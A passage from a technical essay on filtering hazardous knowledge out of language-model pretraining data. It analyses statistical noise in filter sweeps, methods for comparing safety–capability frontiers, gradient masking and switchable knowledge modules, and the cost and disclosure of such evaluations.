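| Self-harm | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.82% | 0.60% |

The first two columns are the best comparison, because the researchers reached 5% and 9.6% by duplicating equal numbers of images from each category, which greatly increased the share of the rare ones. Removing the original unsafe images reduced nudity by 40% but did not reduce hate or self-harm. *No Safe Dose* attributes this difference to what the model has to learn, since drawing a naked body takes specific visual knowledge, whereas whether a scene is hateful depends on how ordinary elements are combined. The rare categories also had few training images to remove, so the lack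 of change in them is weaker evidence.

A filter should therefore work best when the unwanted behaviour depends on information found mainly in the text or images it removes. Factual medical knowledge comes close to meeting this condition, but insults don't. As a filter removes more insulting material, the model's rate of producing insults is likely to level off above zero while its ability to recognise them declines.

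For such targets, a score taken right after pretraining can also be a poor guide to the released model. Taking the table's single-run figures at face value, fine-tuning cut the advantage of removing the last unsafe images in the original image corpus from 4.0 points to 1.3. Medical models that had all been filtered also diverged once the team taught them to refuse. A developer comparing filter settings should score each model twice, before and after the post-training it will receive. The second measurement need not take much compute. In the image study, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning were enough to reproduce the 8.7-point rise in the clean model, whereas pretraining took 100,000 steps.

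## How much of a curve could be chance?

Scoring a model before and after post-training still gives scores from only one training run. A second run on the same filtered data would produce a slightly different model, and a test with different questions would give the same model a different score. It helps to estimate these two errors separately, because adding test questions can't correct for an unlucky training run. The points on a frontier also tend to have benefited from luck, because researchers choose them for their good scores.

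### What the main sweeps repeated

O'Brien and colleagues report one pretraining run for each filter setting. They repeated each attack on prompts or internal activations three times and each fine-tuning attack four times. The error bars in their plots therefore show how much an attack's results vary on one pretrained model, not how much the results would change with another pretraining run. Two of the four fine-tuning runs updated every parameter and two used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead, so the spread across the four runs mixes chance with the difference between the two methods.

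Rathi and Radford repeated their refusal training with three seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices), but started each repeat from the same pretrained model. They used one seed for another test, on about 3,000 ordinary instructions, and warn readers of this when they mention a very slight decline in the filtered models.

The paper reports no repeated pretraining runs, but training at six model sizes partly makes up for this. Token filtering slowed medical learning more than document filtering at every size. If the two methods were equally good, one would come out ahead at all six sizes by chance about 3% of the time. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap at the largest size, where token filtering slowed learning 7,000-fold and document filtering 30-fold. The sweep from 3% to 50% of tokens used only one model size, so the exact position of each point on that curve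 is less certain than the order of the two methods.

### Error from a limited number of questions

If a model answers a fraction *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error here treats the questions as a random sample from all those the test could have included. With 868 questions and an accuracy of 35%, it is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 868), or 1.6 percentage points. For the difference between two such models, the squared standard errors add, giving a standard error of about 2.3 points.

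O'Brien and colleagues' four strictest filters produced multiple-choice forget scores between 33.99% and 36.75%. That 2.8-point spread is only 1.2 standard errors, so we can't tell from this test which of the four works best. The 7.6-point gap between the unfiltered model and the blocklist–blocklist model is about 3.3 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to the choice of questions.

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so its standard error is much smaller, about 0.4 points for one model and 0.6 for a difference. The 1.71-point deficit of blocklist–blocklist is therefore 2.9 standard errors. Because this calculation includes only question error, it shows that these two models differ but not that the blocklist damaged general knowledge. Two new models trained on the same data might not differ in the same way.

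### Using similar filters as rough repeats

Without repeated runs, the four models with the strictest filters can serve as a substitute. Their filters differ, so the spread in their scores includes any real effects of those differences as well as chance. If filtering had a clear effect, the unfiltered model's score should fall outside this spread.

The table gives the standard deviation among the four models and the distance from their mean to the unfiltered model. The last column divides this distance by the standard deviation times √(1 + 1/4), which allows for error in both the single unfiltered score and the mean of four. With so few models, a ratio must exceed about 3.2 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

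| Score | Standard deviation among the four | Unfiltered model minus their mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget, multiple choice | 1.13 | +7.6 | 6.1 |
| Forget average | 0.44 | +9.2 | 18.8 |
| Retain average | 1.07 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| MMLU | 0.78 | +1.1 | 1.3 |
| LAMBADA | 3.02 | −3.4 | 1.0 |

The drop in hazardous knowledge easily passes this test, but none of the changes in general ability do, including the filtered models' higher LAMBADA scores and lower MMLU scores. The blocklist may still have reduced general knowledge slightly, but six models trained once each are too few to show this.

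The ratio of 18.8 is probably too high, because four scores can fall close together by luck. The comparison also depends on a single unfiltered run. If that run had an unusually high forget score, every filter would look more effective than it is.

### What does ±0.4 cover?

Chen and colleagues report scores of 33.7% and 30.8% on hazardous questions, each ±0.4, but don't explain what the ±0.4 represents. It could be a standard error or a wider confidence interval, and it could reflect variation across test questions, repeated evaluations or repeated training runs.

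The 0.4-point interval seems unlikely to be the ordinary standard error from sampling questions. At 33.7% accuracy, a standard error that rounds to 0.4 points would require more than 11,000 questions. WMDP has 3,668, more than half of them about cybersecurity, and even the full set would give a standard error of about 0.8 points. The interval may come from averaging over several prompts or training runs, but it would then leave out much of the uncertainty from having a limited set of questions.

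If ±0.4 is one standard error and the two scores vary independently, the 2.9-point drop has a standard error of 0.4 × √2, or 0.57 points. That makes it about five standard errors. The 33% reduction is less certain, because it divides one uncertain number by another. Its standard error is approximately

(0.4 / 8.7) × √(1 + (5.8 / 8.7)²) ≈ 0.055,

or 5.5 percentage points. A 95% interval would then run from about 22% to 44%. If ±0.4 is already a 95% interval, the range is roughly half as wide.

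The unfiltered score has an especially large effect because every reduction is calculated from it. If the unfiltered model had scored 34.1% instead of 33.7%, the same filtered model would show a 36% reduction. At 33.3%, it would show 30%. When a whole curve uses one unfiltered model as its baseline, an error in that model's score moves all the points together, so the curve can look smooth and still be in the wrong place.

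### How much do training runs vary?

The best public data on this question for small language models come from van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*. They trained ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on about 300 billion tokens of English text. Runs of the same size used the same code, data and training settings but different seeds, which changed the models' starting parameters and how documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences.

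Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues used four tests on which every model beat chance, and found that two of the fifty runs were more than two standard deviations from the mean accuracy for their model size. Both were of 410-million-parameter models, and they were the only runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in training loss).

An outlier of this kind could badly mislead someone tracing a frontier. Damage reduces a model's knowledge of all topics, so its forget and retain scores are both low, as they would be if its training data had been filtered very strictly. If 4% of runs fail this way, a sweep of twelve has a 39% chance of including at least one. The true rate for larger models is unknown. Checking the training log for loss spikes takes almost no effort and would have caught both cases.

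Runs with similar accuracy can still differ on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. From about the 10,000th training step to the end, kappa between seeds was around 0.5. With four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models agree on 62.5% of questions. They give different answers to more than a third of the test, although they trained on the same documents.

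Averaging several tests removes less of this variation than it would if scores on the tests varied independently. The researchers rescaled each test so that scores had a variance of 1 across seeds, then averaged the four tests. With independent variation, the average would have a variance of 0.25. The measured values ranged from 0.58 to 0.98, which suggests that some runs score higher or lower on the tests in general. An average such as O'Brien and colleagues' retain score may therefore be noisier than one would expect from its number of questions.

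Using the same seed for every filter setting doesn't eliminate chance differences between runs. A shared seed can give the models the same starting parameters, but removing documents changes how the remaining ones fit into training sequences, so the models still train on different batches.

The models of O'Brien and colleagues have the same architecture as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, so the smaller Pythia models are a natural comparison. But the O'Brien models are 17 times larger than the largest model in the seed study, and their training ended with a separate annealing stage. The seed study also used only one corpus, so it can't show whether changing the seed matters more than changing the data. The DataDecide suite is better suited to that question because it varies both, although it measures general ability, not hazardous knowledge. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter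 models that another team trained with different seeds on 210 billion tokens, but those checkpoints aren't public.

### Comparing models question by question

When two models take the same test, a paired comparison is more precise than comparing their total scores. Questions that are easy for both models or hard for both add to the error in each model's score but don't help determine which model is better. A paired comparison counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

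Suppose model A alone is right on *b* questions and model B alone on *c*. The difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the four strict models differ by 24 correct answers out of 868. Whether this gap is statistically significant depends on how many questions only one of the two models answered correctly, which can't be determined from the published totals.

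| Questions that only one model gets right | Standard error of the difference | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 397 (the two models' answers are unrelated) | 2.3 points | 1.2 |
| 300 | 2.0 points | 1.4 |
| 200 | 1.6 points | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1.1 points | 2.4 |

The kappa of 0.5 roughly indicates which row applies. Two models with that level of agreement would give different answers to about 325 of the 868 questions. Both would be wrong on some of these, but three of the six possible pairs of different options include the correct one, so a reasonable range is 163 to 325 questions that only one model gets right. The gap would then be 1.3 to 1.9 standard errors. Pairing makes the comparison more precise, but probably not enough to rule out chance.

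The observed spread of 2.8 points is the gap between the best and worst of four models, which is larger on average than the gap between two models picked beforehand. With the same range of disagreement, four models trained with identical filters would typically show a spread of 2 to 3 points.

The unfiltered model and blocklist–blocklist differ by 66 correct answers. If exactly one of the two models is right on 300 questions, that gap is 3.8 standard errors rather than 3.3. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so anyone can rerun the test and calculate the exact figure without further training.

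### The best of several lucky points

Suppose a developer tests five equally good filters. Each score contains some random error, and the developer picks the filter with the best score. On average, that score is 1.16 standard errors better than the filter's true score, or almost 2 points if the standard error is 1.6 points. The bias grows with the number of filters tested, reaching 1.54 standard errors for the best of ten.

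A frontier selects on two scores at once, and chance can even create the appearance of a trade-off. If *k* equally good settings have independent errors on both axes, the expected number of points on the frontier is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

If five filter settings had identical effects and their safety and capability scores differed only through independent noise, an average of 2.3 settings would be on the frontier, meaning that no other setting beat them on both scores. A plot would therefore usually show two or three settings on the frontier, with the safest of them appearing the least capable, and it would look like a normal frontier.

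Selection bias shrinks as the true differences between filter settings grow relative to the noise. It is negligible when comparing a strict filter with no filter, but important when choosing between neighbouring thresholds. O'Brien and colleagues trained six models, and the one with the highest retain average, blocklist–classifier, scored 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of all six. If the six were equally capable, the best would still score 1.27 standard deviations above the mean on average, so a lead of this size isn't unusual.

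Chen and colleagues chose one of three filters and then one threshold from the same sweep that supplied their headline result. They looked for a threshold with a large drop on hazardous questions and little damage elsewhere, and luck can contribute to both. Some of the 33% reduction may therefore disappear in a new run. If they had picked the best of five equally good thresholds, and ±0.4 were the standard error, selection would account for nearly half a point of the 2.9-point drop, and the corrected reduction would be about 28%. Their thresholds weren't equally good, so the actual bias is probably smaller.

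### Correcting the frontier

The most direct correction is to train the chosen settings again with new seeds and report only the new scores. The new scores did not affect which settings were chosen, so they don't have the selection bias of the original scores. Averaging an old score with one new score would leave half of that bias.

When new training runs would take too much compute, researchers can use a bootstrap to estimate how much the frontier depends on the choice of test questions. They draw questions at random from the original test, allowing repeats, and score every model on the same draw. They repeat this thousands of times and count how often each model lands on the frontier. A setting that appears in 95% of the frontiers is a more reliable choice than one that appears in 40%. However, if each setting has only one model, the bootstrap can't account for variation between training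 runs.

A third approach is to fit a curve instead of treating each point as a separate result. In a threshold sweep, the forget score should normally fall or stay flat as the threshold drops. Isotonic regression finds the closest curve with this property. When two neighbouring scores are in the wrong order, it replaces both with their average.

| Documents removed | Measured forget score | Fitted forget score |
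|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 38.5% |
| 2% | 39% | 38.5% |
| 4% | 35% | 35.5% |
| 8% | 36% | 35.5% |
| 16% | 34% | 34% |

In this invented example, removing 4% of documents looks safer than removing 8% on the measured scores, but the two are equal on the fitted curve. The fit is least reliable at the ends, where each point has a neighbour on only one side. It also assumes that stricter filtering doesn't raise the forget score, though replacement text could raise it. This assumption is even less secure for retain scores and for behaviour such as toxicity, where removing text can help.

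### Twelve thresholds, or four with three seeds?

A developer who has the budget for twelve training runs could try twelve thresholds once each or four thresholds three times each. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 1 point for scores from repeated runs.

| | Twelve thresholds, one run each | Four thresholds, three runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of each threshold's score | 1.0 point | 0.58 points |
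| Standard error of the difference between two thresholds | 1.4 points | 0.82 points |
| Average luck in the best score, if all are equally good | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Expected frontier points, if all are equally good | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Direct estimate of seed variance | No | Yes |

Training three seeds at each of four thresholds is better for choosing between specific settings. It also makes a failed run easier to recognise, because the other two models at that threshold should score much higher. However, the curve could bend sharply between two thresholds without anyone noticing.

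Testing twelve thresholds with one run each shows more of the curve's shape, and the single runs are more useful than the table suggests. If the developer fits a straight line to the results, every run contributes to it, so both designs estimate the line with an average standard error of about 0.4 points at the tested thresholds. The main risk is picking a favourite point from the twelve and trusting its score.

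A sensible compromise is to train nine filtered models at different thresholds and three unfiltered ones. Each filtered model is compared with the unfiltered baseline, so repeating the baseline improves every comparison. The standard error of each difference falls from 1.4 points to 1.15, and the three unfiltered runs give a first estimate of seed variance. Nine thresholds are still enough to show most bends in a curve. Any extra runs the budget later allows should go to the settings the developer is considering.

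Twelve full runs at the scale O'Brien and colleagues used would take about 188,000 GPU-hours. Repeating only the annealing stage would take much less compute, and the team released pre-annealing checkpoints for the unfiltered model and three filter settings. Three annealing runs from each of these four checkpoints, with the data in a different order each time, would take only slightly more compute than one full pretraining run. These runs would probably understate seed variance because each group of three shares its first 500 billion tokens, but they would test whether the differences on LAMBADA, which emerged during annealing, are more than chance.

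## How can a fixed-recipe benchmark compare two curves?

Repeated runs show how far to trust each point on a curve, but not which of two filters is better. DataComp-LM can rank datasets by an average test score, whereas a sweep gives each filter a set of score pairs. There are several reasonable ways to choose the better of two such sets, and they can lead to different results.

### Four measures on one example

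In this invented example, two filters start from the same unfiltered model and use the same recipe. All scores are percentages. Filter X has an accurate classifier that misses some kinds of hazardous text. Filter Y's hazard scores are noisier, but they cover every kind.

| Tokens removed | X: forget | X: retain | Y: forget | Y: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| 2% | 44 | 69 | 54 | 68 |
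| 8% | 40 | 67 | 42 | 66 |
| 20% | 36 | 59 | 30 | 62 |

The simplest method is to compare the filters row by row, with each removing the same share of tokens. X dominates Y at 2% and 8%, and Y dominates X at 20%. Rathi and Radford compared their classifiers this way, with 20% of tokens removed. Every number in this comparison comes from a trained model, and both filters need the same amount of replacement text.

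A developer with a safety target would rather compare retain scores at the same forget score. Suppose the target is 44%. X has a model there, with a retain score of 69. Y doesn't, so its score has to come from the line between its two nearest models:

66 + (68 − 66) × (44 − 42) / (54 − 42) ≈ 66.3

X wins by 2.7 points. With a target of 36%, Y wins 64 to 59. The curves cross at a forget score of 39%, so the better filter depends on whether the target is above or below 39%.

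The area under the frontier avoids choosing a target. It is easiest to read as an average retain score over the range of forget scores that both filters reach, from *a* to *b*:

average = (1 / (b − a)) × ∫ r(f) df

Here the range is 36% to 60%. X averages 68.2 and Y averages 67.0, so X wins.

The dominated area starts from a reference point that is no better than any acceptable model. It is the area of all the score pairs that beat the reference point but that at least one trained model matches or beats. With a reference point of 60% forget and 50% retain, the areas are

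X: (40 − 36) × 9 + (44 − 40) × 17 + (60 − 44) × 19 = 408

Y: (42 − 30) × 12 + (54 − 42) × 16 + (60 − 54) × 18 = 444

Y now wins because the dominated area includes its forget scores down to 30%, while the average left out scores below 36%, where X has no models. The result also depends on the reference point. If the developer won't accept a retain score below 60, X wins with an area of 172 to Y's 144. The two filters tie when the lowest acceptable retain score is 56.

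| Measure | Winner | Useful for deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores at equal share removed | X at 2% and 8%, Y at 20% | Which filter makes better use of a fixed amount of removed text |
| Retain score at equal forget score | X above 39%, Y below | Which filter to use for a known safety target |
| Average retain score, 36% to 60% forget | X | Which filter to adopt before anyone has set a target |
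| Dominated area | Y if the retain floor is below 56, X if it is above | Which filter offers the better range of acceptable models |

A finer sweep can also increase the dominated area. If the developer trained one more model with filter Y and it scored 36% and 64%, on the existing line, Y's area would rise from 444 to 456 without any improvement in the filter. The areas of two filters are therefore comparable only if both sweeps use the same number of settings.

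A benchmark should probably first report retain scores at two or three forget targets fixed in advance. Choosing the targets after seeing the curves would let the organisers choose the winner. If they also publish every point, readers with other priorities can calculate other comparisons.

### Gradient masking against two filters

Some alternatives to filtering don't remove any text, so they can be compared with it only by score. *Beyond Data Filtering*, from December 2025, tests one of these, selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of each layer for the forget domain. Text labelled as belonging to that domain updates only the reserved parameters. Some text confidently labelled harmless trains the rest of the model with the reserved part switched off, and all remaining text trains the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

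The method is meant to cope with labelling mistakes. Once the reserved part has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates that part and has less effect on the rest of the model.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. The weak filter removed articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier had labeled as biology. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which served as the near domain. The table gives each method's compute penalty, which is the percentage less training compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

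| Method | Biology | Near domain | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The differences on biology are larger than they look. A penalty of 95% is a 20-fold compute slowdown, 96% is 25-fold and 99% is 100-fold. The unfiltered models used for the conversion had between 34 million and 254 million parameters, which covers only about a 56-fold range of compute. The 100-fold figure for gradient masking relies on extending the fitted line beyond that range, and rounding alone could put it between 67-fold and 200-fold.

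Gradient masking dominates the strict filter on biology and the near domain. It doesn't dominate the weak filter, which does far less damage to the near domain. Both filters do better than masking on general knowledge, where their penalties are negative partly because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on other subjects in place of the removed biology.

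The paper's case for gradient masking rests instead on curves that plot checkpoints saved during training. At any given retain loss, masking has the highest forget loss, which is good evidence that it does more than weaken the model overall. But each filter's curve follows one setting through training, whereas a threshold sweep would compare finished models trained with different settings. The researchers tested two filter settings and one main masking setting. An intermediate filter, such as one that removed biology and medicine but kept chemistry, might have come close to masking's result.

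### What label errors do to the comparison

The same paper includes an experiment closer to a sweep, using models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. The researchers varied the fraction of Spanish text that a simulated classifier caught and the fraction of English text that it wrongly flagged, then compared masking with filtering at each combination. Someone with a real classifier could find each of its thresholds on this grid and see roughly how the two methods compare there.

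Unless the classifier caught all the Spanish, masking removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did, especially when the classifier caught 40% to 80% of it. But masking also had higher English loss across most of the grid, so neither method dominated. The experiment didn't equalize compute, because each filtered model made one pass over the remaining text and so trained for less time when the classifier flagged more.

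Leakage measures how well masking contains the text that a classifier misses. The researchers left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The model learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If that continued at much larger sizes, it would be a strong argument for masking, since frontier models may learn more from each missed document.

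### Switchable modules

Filtering and masking both produce a model without knowledge of the forget domain, but a developer may also want a version for vetted users that keeps it. The main masking setup did this poorly, with a compute penalty on biology of 85% even before the researchers deleted the reserved parameters. A looser setup reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, but its penalty after deletion was 88%, lower than either filter's.

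Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to switch knowledge on and off, in a 2026 project run by AE Studio with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. Text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module, and a setting controls how often it also updates the general parameters (half the time in their experiments on real data). A developer can then delete any combination of modules, so four subjects give 16 versions of one model.

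On children's stories, filtering had a compute ratio of 0.96 on general text and 0.78 on removed topics, while GRAM had 0.94 and 0.77. The unfiltered model scores 1 on this measure. The team swept GRAM more finely than the filter. As the share of restricted text that also updated the general parameters rose from 0 to 100%, GRAM's score rose from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics and from 0.90 to 0.97 on general text. Interpolation gives GRAM about 0.94 on general text when its score on removed topics matches filtering's 0.78. The difference from filtering's 0.96 is within the margin of error.

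The team ran no such sweep on real data. At 800 million parameters, they compared one GRAM setting with filters that removed whole labelled datasets, and the results were close. GRAM trained on slightly less text to make up for its extra parameters, so it used the same compute as one ordinary run. Filtering took five runs to produce five versions. The compute GRAM saves therefore depends on how many versions a developer needs, and it saves none for a single open-weight release.

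GRAM did much better than filtering when the researchers hid half of the labels. In 400-million-parameter models, its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, and it gave up only 0.03 on general text. But the filter had a recall of 50% and couldn't be made stricter, whereas a developer using a real classifier would lower the threshold and accept some loss in the near domain. The researchers also adjusted GRAM's architecture for this test. Real classifiers make label errors that aren't random, and Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

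Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM's limits. Nobody has tested GRAM at frontier scale or in a production pipeline, and Anthropic hasn't applied it to any Claude model. The evaluations measure next-word prediction rather than performance on real tasks. Some dual-use knowledge may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method, including filtering, to separate.

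The project also shows why the recipe has to stay fixed. Large training runs often add up updates from several small batches before applying them to the model. At 200 million parameters, changing how these batches were grouped moved GRAM's score on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11, and the unfiltered model's from 0.76 to 1.00. GRAM's 5-billion-parameter run used one grouping and its smaller runs used the other. Roland and colleagues attribute an odd jump in GRAM's retained score at the largest size to this change, but a reader who saw only the curve could easily have attributed it to scale.

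### A protocol for the sweep

A benchmark for hazard filters could keep DataComp-LM's standard training code and add five rules.

1. Every filter gives each document in the same pool a hazard score. A blocklist can do this by counting flagged terms per thousand words.
2. Every filter removes 0%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% of tokens. The organisers report the raw threshold and the share of documents for each setting.
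3. All models have the same token budget, and replacement text comes from a larger pool that the same filter has screened. If the pool is too small for this, the benchmark also needs a random-removal control.
4. Every model takes the same tests of the forget domain, the near domain and general ability, before and after a standard fine-tuning attack.
5. Each entrant releases the identifiers of the documents removed at each setting.

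The attack needs a fixed size because published attacks differ in size. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used up to 300 million. A filter that withstands the smaller attack may fail against the larger one.

Other researchers could use the identifiers to estimate precision from a sample labeled by experts, without rerunning the classifier. They could also see where two filters disagree. If X and Y both remove 8% of tokens but only half of those tokens are the same, researchers could look for the cause of a difference in scores in the text that only one filter removes.

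The identifiers are also a risk, because a list of the highest-scoring documents in a public corpus would direct readers to its most hazardous text. Replacing names with hashes (short codes computed from each document) wouldn't help much, since anyone with the corpus could compute the same codes. Restricting access would work better. Researchers already have to apply to use the collection of weapons-related papers from which O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist.

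### What the sweep would cost

Comparing two filters on this grid takes 13 training runs, ten with filtered data and three without. The three unfiltered runs use different seeds and serve as a shared baseline. The table uses an assumed rental price of $2.50 per H100-hour. The figures for the smaller model are scaled down from O'Brien and colleagues' 15,632 hours in proportion to parameters times tokens.

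| | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 521 million parameters, 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 15,632 hours | about 22 hours |
| 13 runs | 203,000 hours | 290 hours |
| Rental cost of 13 runs | $508,000 | $730 |

The cost at the larger size could be much higher. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining contract was worth $476,000. If models with the same main-stage filter shared that stage, the six final models took as much compute as about 4.2 full runs, or about $114,000 per run. At that rate, 13 runs would cost about $1.5 million. The contract presumably also paid for trial runs and other experiments, so the lower figure is a better guide for a team with a working pipeline.

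At the smaller size, even three seeds for every setting would cost less than $2,000 in compute. However, the comparison would have to rely on loss, and the filters that work best for models this small may be too loose for a large one.

A cheaper plan is to run the full grid at 521 million parameters and check the result with five large runs. These would cover one unfiltered model and, for each filter, both the setting that looked best in the small models and the next stricter one. That would take about 78,000 hours, or $195,000 at the assumed price.

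### What developers disclose

*Beyond Data Filtering* cites documents from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google as evidence that frontier developers increasingly filter their pretraining data. But knowing that a developer filters isn't enough to place its model on a curve. Chen and colleagues published curves and one threshold but not the share of data removed. O'Brien and colleagues came closest to full disclosure by publishing their thresholds, the shares of documents removed, code, training data and models.

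Reports on finished models tend to summarise safety by how the models behave. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active per token. Its abstract reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, and places it on a Pareto frontier of open-weight models. That frontier compares finished models from several developers, so differences in architecture, data and post-training all affect it. Refusal rates also do not measure what knowledge the weights contain.

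Expecting a curve at Beam's full size would be unreasonable, because Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens and each additional point would take about 150 times as much compute as one of O'Brien and colleagues' runs. A developer that filters its data could still publish the threshold, the shares of documents and tokens removed, and precision on a labelled sample without training any more models. Producing a curve from small models trained on the same filtered corpus would add very little compute to a run that large.
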